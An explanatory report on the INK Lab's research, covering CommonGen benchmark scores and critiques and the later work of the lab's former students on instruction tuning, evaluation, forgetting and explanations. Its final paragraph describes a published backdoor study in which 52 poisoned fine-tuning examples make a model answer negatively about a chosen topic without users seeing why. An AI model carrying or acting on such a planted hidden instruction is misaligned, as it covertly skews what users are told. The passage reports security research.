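The main score, SPICE, compares the objects and relationships in the model's sentence with those in sentences people wrote. T5-Large, the best model, scored 28.9, and people scored 52.4 when the team compared each person's sentence with the others. The published abstract of *CommonGen* gives 31.6 and 63.5 instead, because the team later added a fifth human sentence for each test item and recalculated all the scores.

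The human score shows the main weakness of this measure. People get only about half the points because there are many sensible scenes with a dog and a frisbee, and theirs may differ from the reference scenes. A good model can lose points for the same reason. SPICE did put the six best models in nearly the same order as human judges, so it was a reasonable way to compare systems in 2020.

USC INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard* has entries from many groups, including Microsoft, Alibaba, Carnegie Mellon and Fudan University, and the top SPICE score reached 34.6 in June 2022. Researchers also used CommonGen to test methods of making models use required words. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) used it this way, as did *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), which tested models without first training them on it. An extension of NeuroLogic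 from AI2 and the University of Washington won a best-paper award in 2022. Both institutions had taken part in CommonGen, so this uptake wasn't wholly independent.

Chat models needed different scoring. AI2's *CommonGen-Lite* has GPT-4 Turbo choose between a model's sentence and a person's for 400 of the word sets. The overall score multiplies three percentages: how often the model uses all the words, how often it uses them as the right part of speech, and how often its sentence wins or ties. GPT-4 scored 45.1 and the small model Yi-6B scored 10.1. A person whose sentences won half the time would score 48.6, so GPT-4 had almost matched people by this measure.

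The judge belonged to the same family as the leading models, which may have helped them. The count of required words can also be too strict. For "demonstrate, machine, sew, use", one GPT-4 version wrote "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine by making a small pouch." The judge preferred this to the human sentence, but the model lost credit because "sewing" didn't count as the verb "sew". No one has kept the official ranking up to date. Its code last changed in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

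Other researchers, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), made the task harder in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* by requiring the words to appear in a given order. They took 192 sets of four words, tried all 24 orders of each and tested 36 models. Llama 3.1 405B used 98.9% of the words, but when it used all four, they were in the right order only about 75% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure was 55%. Gemma 2 2B, given "dock, dog, jump, water", wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" whatever the required order.

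This version distinguished well between the models of its time, but the skill it adds to the test is following instructions. A model that ignores the required order to write a more natural sentence may be showing good common sense. Sakai and colleagues took their prompts from FLAN, a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions. FLAN includes six templates for CommonGen, so the scores of models trained on that part of it partly reflect that training.

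The newest scores come from *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026), which used GPT-4o to compare sentences written by openly available models with human ones. Without special training, Qwen 2.5 14B won or tied 45.2% of the time, Gemma 3 27B 31.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.0%. The test can therefore still distinguish between mid-sized open models, but these aren't the strongest models of 2026.

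Zhang and colleagues found more fault with CommonGen as training material. They report that 83% of its word sets have fewer than two example sentences, and that some examples are near-duplicates or incomplete. Training on CommonGen made five of their six best-performing models write more varied sentences, but it lowered the rate of wins and ties for three of the six. Qwen 2.5 14B's rate fell to 38.5%. When they trained the same model on sentences written by a larger Qwen model, its rate rose to 52.0%.

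## Where did the lab's students go, and what did they work on next?

Nearly all of the lab's former doctoral students went to technology companies. The alumni list in INK Lab's *Undergrads and Master's Students* has eleven of them, ten with company posts. The eleventh, Bill Yuchen Lin, is listed at AI2 but has since left for a company too. Most have also moved away from work on explanations. Lin turned to training and testing chat models, and Xisen Jin to studying what models forget. Several others have applied jobs whose titles suggest work on products. Brihi Joshi, who was still a doctoral student in May 2026, continues to study explanations.

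### Bill Yuchen Lin

Bill Yuchen Lin led KagNet and CommonGen. His doctorate also seems to have been on common sense, judging by the slides for his qualifying exam, *Improving Language Models with Common-Sense Knowledge for Reasoning* (2021). He finished his PhD under Ren in 2022 and became a Young Investigator at AI2, hosted by Yejin Choi, according to Underline's *Bill Yuchen Lin*.

Bill Yuchen Lin later joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. 凤凰网's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese news article from 14 June, names him among the engineers who stayed after all the founders except Musk had left. It places him with those working on reasoning, coding and post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, and in May Musk announced that it would become SpaceXAI, according to headlines collected in DoNews' *xAI*. Lin also has an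 affiliate post at the University of Washington, although the university's *Bill Yuchen Lin* still lists AI2 as his main employer.

At AI2, Lin had questioned how much post-training changes a model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune it on sample conversations, and often on people's preferences between answers, before releasing it as a chatbot. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. They had the fine-tuned model answer a question. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked that token.

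For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the base and chat models ranked the same token first about 78% of the time. The chat model's top token was among the base model's top three about 92% of the time. Most differences were stylistic, such as greetings, linking words and safety disclaimers. The team concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to present knowledge it already has.

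If so, a good prompt might do the same job. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three fixed examples of well-written answers before each question, without changing the base model's parameters. The team tested it on 1,000 requests and used OpenAI's models to evaluate the answers. Strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their fine-tuned versions, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

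The token comparison makes fine-tuning look less important than it is. The base model predicts each token from what the chat model has written so far, and much of any sentence is predictable from its beginning. If the chat model starts with "I'm sorry, but", the base model will probably continue with a refusal, and nearly every later token will count as agreement. The few tokens that differ may determine what kind of answer the user gets.

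The prompting result is better evidence because the base model has to write the whole answer itself, but later work only partly confirmed it. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that URIAL did worse than fine-tuning on MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbots, especially with more capable base models. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap. Both studies also predate the reasoning models of 2026, which go through far more training by trial and error, so the percentages for Llama 2 may not apply to them.

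Lin then worked on ways to compare chatbots. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 1,024 difficult requests chosen from more than a million real conversations. A language model grades each answer using a checklist written for that request. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so WildBench can count a pair as a tie when one answer is only slightly better but much longer. For the leading models, its comparison scores correlated at 0.98 with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. That makes it a cheap substitute for the votes, but it inherits any flaws in them, including any tendency to prefer a convincing answer to a correct one.

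### Qinyuan Ye

Ye was a doctoral student in the lab from 2019 to 2025 and is now a research scientist at Salesforce. Ye's thesis examined how training on some language tasks helps a model with others. *Cross-Task Generalization Abilities of Large Language Models* (Ye, 2024) divided the work into building tests of this ability, designing models that have more of it, and analysing and predicting it in existing models.

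*CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) tested whether training a model on one group of language tasks helps it learn a new task from a few examples. It converted 160 existing datasets into a common format in which the model reads text and writes text. After the initial training, the model gets 16 examples per category if the new task is classification, and 32 examples otherwise.

Practice on other tasks did help the model learn new ones, and the choice of practice tasks mattered. For new classification tasks, though, practising on other kinds of task helped about as much as practising on classification, so the model was carrying over something more general than skill at sorting text into categories. The experiments used BART, a small model by today's standards, and fine-tuned it again for each new task, whereas users of current chat models usually just put a few examples in the prompt.

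Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington soon adapted CrossFit to train a model to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt, with no further change to its parameters. Their paper, *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), used 142 datasets drawn from CrossFit and an earlier question-answering collection.

For the third part of the thesis, Ye worked with Robin Jia. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on records from BIG-bench, a large set of tests contributed by many research groups. The network predicted a score from the model's family and size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. On records held out at random, its predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores. This is an easy test, because the training data usually included the same model on other tasks and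 the same task with other models. Predicting the scores of a new model family is harder, and more useful to someone deciding which tests to run. For that purpose, the team found a set of tasks that was as informative as BIG-bench Hard, a popular shortlist, and a third of the size.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) examines what happens inside a model when it learns from examples, using a deliberately odd task. The prompt contains sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". Someone who spots the pattern will answer 7. A language model's training data contains a vast amount of correct arithmetic and very little of this kind, so the model has to work out the extra step from the prompt.

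The team used path patching, which tests whether one part of a network influences another. They ran the model on two prompts, one with off-by-one sums and one with ordinary sums. Then they copied a single component's output from one run into the other, along one route at a time, and measured how far the answer moved between 6 and 7. Components that moved it were part of the mechanism.

These turned out to be attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect, at each worked example, the mismatch between the sum the model predicted and the number in the prompt. Others retrieve that mismatch at the last equals sign and add it to the ordinary answer. Several heads work in parallel, each contributing part of the "+1".

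Researchers already knew of "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. The heads in this study do something similar with an operation instead of a word. The same heads also contributed when the model had to give the letter after the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and when it had to add in base 8. This suggests the mechanism isn't specific to one unusual kind of addition.

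This explanation differs from those in the lab's work on rationales. The researchers intervene on the model's internal calculations and see what changes, rather than having the model write about how it reached 7, so the evidence bears directly on faithfulness. But this approach requires a very narrow question. Explaining how the model adds one took a whole paper, and nobody can yet explain in this much detail why a model recommends one medical treatment over another.

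### Xisen Jin

Jin was one of the two lead researchers on the hate-speech study, which corrected a classifier by training it further. Teaching a model something new in this way is known to sometimes make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. Jin spent much of the rest of the PhD, which ran from 2019 to 2025, on predicting which questions a model would start to get wrong.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some old training examples in with the new. There are far too many old examples to replay them all, and most weren't at risk of being forgotten. *Predicting Example Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin and Ren's overview of two papers from 2024, describes ways to find the ones that are.

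The first paper looked at individual examples. One predictor was based on the assumption that when learning a new example shifts the model's scores for possible outputs, the scores for similar old examples will shift in a similar way. This gives a reason for each prediction. It worked tolerably for BART but failed for T5 models. A second predictor, a classifier that compares the model's internal representations of the two examples, did better but gave less explanation for its predictions. The less interpretable tool was therefore more useful in this case, although the group had spent years working on explanations.

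The second paper looked at whole tasks and used a matrix. Each row is a new task, each column is an old example, and the entry is how much worse the model does on that example after learning that task:

z(i, j) = loss on example j after learning task i − loss on example j before

Jin and Ren found that the patterns in this table are usually simple, so missing entries can be predicted, much as a film site predicts a customer's ratings from those of people with similar taste. A new task needs only a few known entries, which can come from a trial run of training and a check on a small sample of old examples. The method finds the earlier tasks that did the most similar damage to that sample and takes a weighted average of their rows to predict the damage to everything else. For example, if a new task harms the sample in nearly the same way as an earlier task on legal questions, and the legal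 task also made the model forget a particular recipe, that recipe is a good candidate for replay.

The table shows how much replay helped, and lower is better in every column. The first two columns give the drop in exact-match score on old examples, so zero would mean no forgetting. The last column gives log perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts its old training text.

| Old examples replayed | FLAN-T5-780M | FLAN-T5-3B | OLMo-7B (log perplexity) |
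|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.463% | 4.384% | 2.3092 |
| Chosen at random | 3.267% | 1.910% | 2.2747 |
| Those predicted to be forgotten | 0.301% | 0.138% | 2.2730 |
| Those actually forgotten | 0.189% | 0.030% | 2.2711 |

The last row is an upper limit, because it requires checking every old example after training. For the FLAN-T5 models, prediction removed more than 90% of the forgetting that random replay had left. For OLMo-7B, the model in the matrix study, random replay already achieved about nine-tenths of the best possible improvement, and prediction achieved about half of the rest. The two studies used different methods and measures, so the table can't show whether prediction matters less for larger models. It does show that the FLAN-T5 figures shouldn't be read as typical.

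Jin is now a research scientist at Sahara AI, the company that Ren runs.

### Peifeng Wang

Muhao Chen and Ren advised Wang, who left the lab in 2023. The LUKA Group and the INK Lab both list him as a research scientist at Meta.

Wang's doctoral work repeatedly addressed how to get a model's reasoning into a form that people can inspect. Before PINTO and SCOTT, Wang tried to do this with knowledge graphs, but graphs such as ConceptNet are often missing the link needed to answer a question. In *Connecting the Dots* (2020), Wang, Peng and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on paths sampled from ConceptNet. The model could then write a new path between a concept in the question and one in a possible answer, even where the graph had none. This improved accuracy by up to 6% over methods that used only the stored facts.

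The team also reported that the generated paths were mostly readable and relevant. The lab's own experiments with scrambled graphs showed in the same year that these qualities aren't enough to establish that an answer depends on the paths. PINTO and SCOTT can be seen as Wang's response, since both train models to make their answers depend on their explanations.

### Brihi Joshi

In May 2026, Joshi was a fifth-year PhD candidate under Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta, and the lab's alumni list doesn't include Joshi. Joshi's doctorate is about how AI systems can adapt to individual users. This follows fairly directly from the human-utility study, since one possible reason rationales fail to help is that a single explanation can't suit everybody.

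*ELI-Why* (Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can adjust their explanations to a reader's level of education. It has about 13,400 "why" questions, which the team asked models to answer for readers in elementary school, high school and graduate school. In one experiment, people acting as teachers judged which of the three levels each explanation suited. GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations that laypeople had put together and about 33% for guessing.

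In a second experiment, people judged as learners whether explanations met their own needs, and rated GPT-4's about 20% less suitable on average than human ones. Automatic measures of reading level also showed a weakness in other families of models, whose explanations for the three audiences were hard to tell apart.

Suitability is a weaker measure than the one in the human-utility study, where people answered a question before and after reading. A reader can find an explanation right for their level and still learn nothing from it. But the earlier method needs questions with a short correct answer, unlike "Why is the sky blue?" GPT-4 is an old model, so the 50% is weak evidence of how well today's assistants would do.

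*PB&J* (Joshi, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which began as an internship at Apple, has a model write rationales for a person's choices instead of its own. A developer who wants a model to predict someone's opinions usually gives it a persona, which might include the person's age, education and some earlier survey answers. PB&J also has the model write a reason why the person might have given each earlier answer. These reasons draw on a theory from psychology, such as the Big Five personality traits or "primal world beliefs", which are basic beliefs such as whether the world is a safe place. The model then predicts new answers from the persona and the reasons together.

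The added reasons improved predictions of both survey opinions and film ratings. Those based on people's beliefs did about as well as reasons that people had written themselves. But the generated reasons aren't necessarily the person's own. Someone may oppose a new tax because of a bad experience with a tax office, while the model's explanation is a general distrust of others. Both accounts could predict the next answer equally well, so an explanation of a person's opinion, like one of a model's output, can be plausible without being faithful.

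### Other former members

The posts below come from the INK Lab's list, which is undated. Lin's entry shows that it can fall behind.

| Name | Time in the lab | Research there | Listed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shushan Arakelyan | 2017–2024 | Language models for computer code | Research scientist, Microsoft |
| Aaron Chan | 2017–2022 | Extracting rationales; knowledge graphs | Researcher, Sahara AI |
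| Woojeong Jin | 2018–2024 | Models that combine images and text | Applied scientist, Hippocratic AI |
| Jun Yan | 2019–2024 | Hidden attacks on language models | Research scientist, Google |
| Pei Zhou | 2019–2024 | Common sense and dialogue | Senior applied scientist, Microsoft |
| Soumya Sanyal | 2020–2025 | Logical reasoning | Applied scientist, Amazon Web Services |
| Skyler Hallinan | 2024–2026 | Detecting what a model has trained on | Technical staff, Microsoft AI |
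| Siyuan Wang (postdoc) | 2024–2026 | Reasoning with rules | Postdoctoral fellow, Chinese University of Hong Kong |

Arakelyan's thesis was *Building Generalizable Language Models for Code Processing*, according to ISI's *Alumni* (2023). Chan led UNIREX and SalKG, and did more work on explanations than anyone else in the table. Chan and Xisen Jin now work for Ren's company.

Sanyal approached faithfulness through logical reasoning. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) answers questions from a list of facts and if-then rules. One component picks a rule, a second picks the facts it needs, and a third writes the conclusion, which joins the list for the next round. The third component receives only the chosen rule and facts, so the steps of the written proof are the steps that produced the answer. This makes the proof about as faithful as a rationale can be, although it doesn't show why the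 first component picked the rule it did. The method also needs the relevant knowledge written as explicit rules, which everyday questions seldom provide.

Yan's work is the furthest from explanations and the closest to security. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan and colleagues showed how an attacker could make a model behave as if it had been given a secret instruction whenever a chosen topic came up. Adding 52 doctored examples, about 0.1% of the total, to a model's fine-tuning data raised the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. Users would see nothing unusual in their prompts, and a fluent rationale from the model would not help them find the cause.
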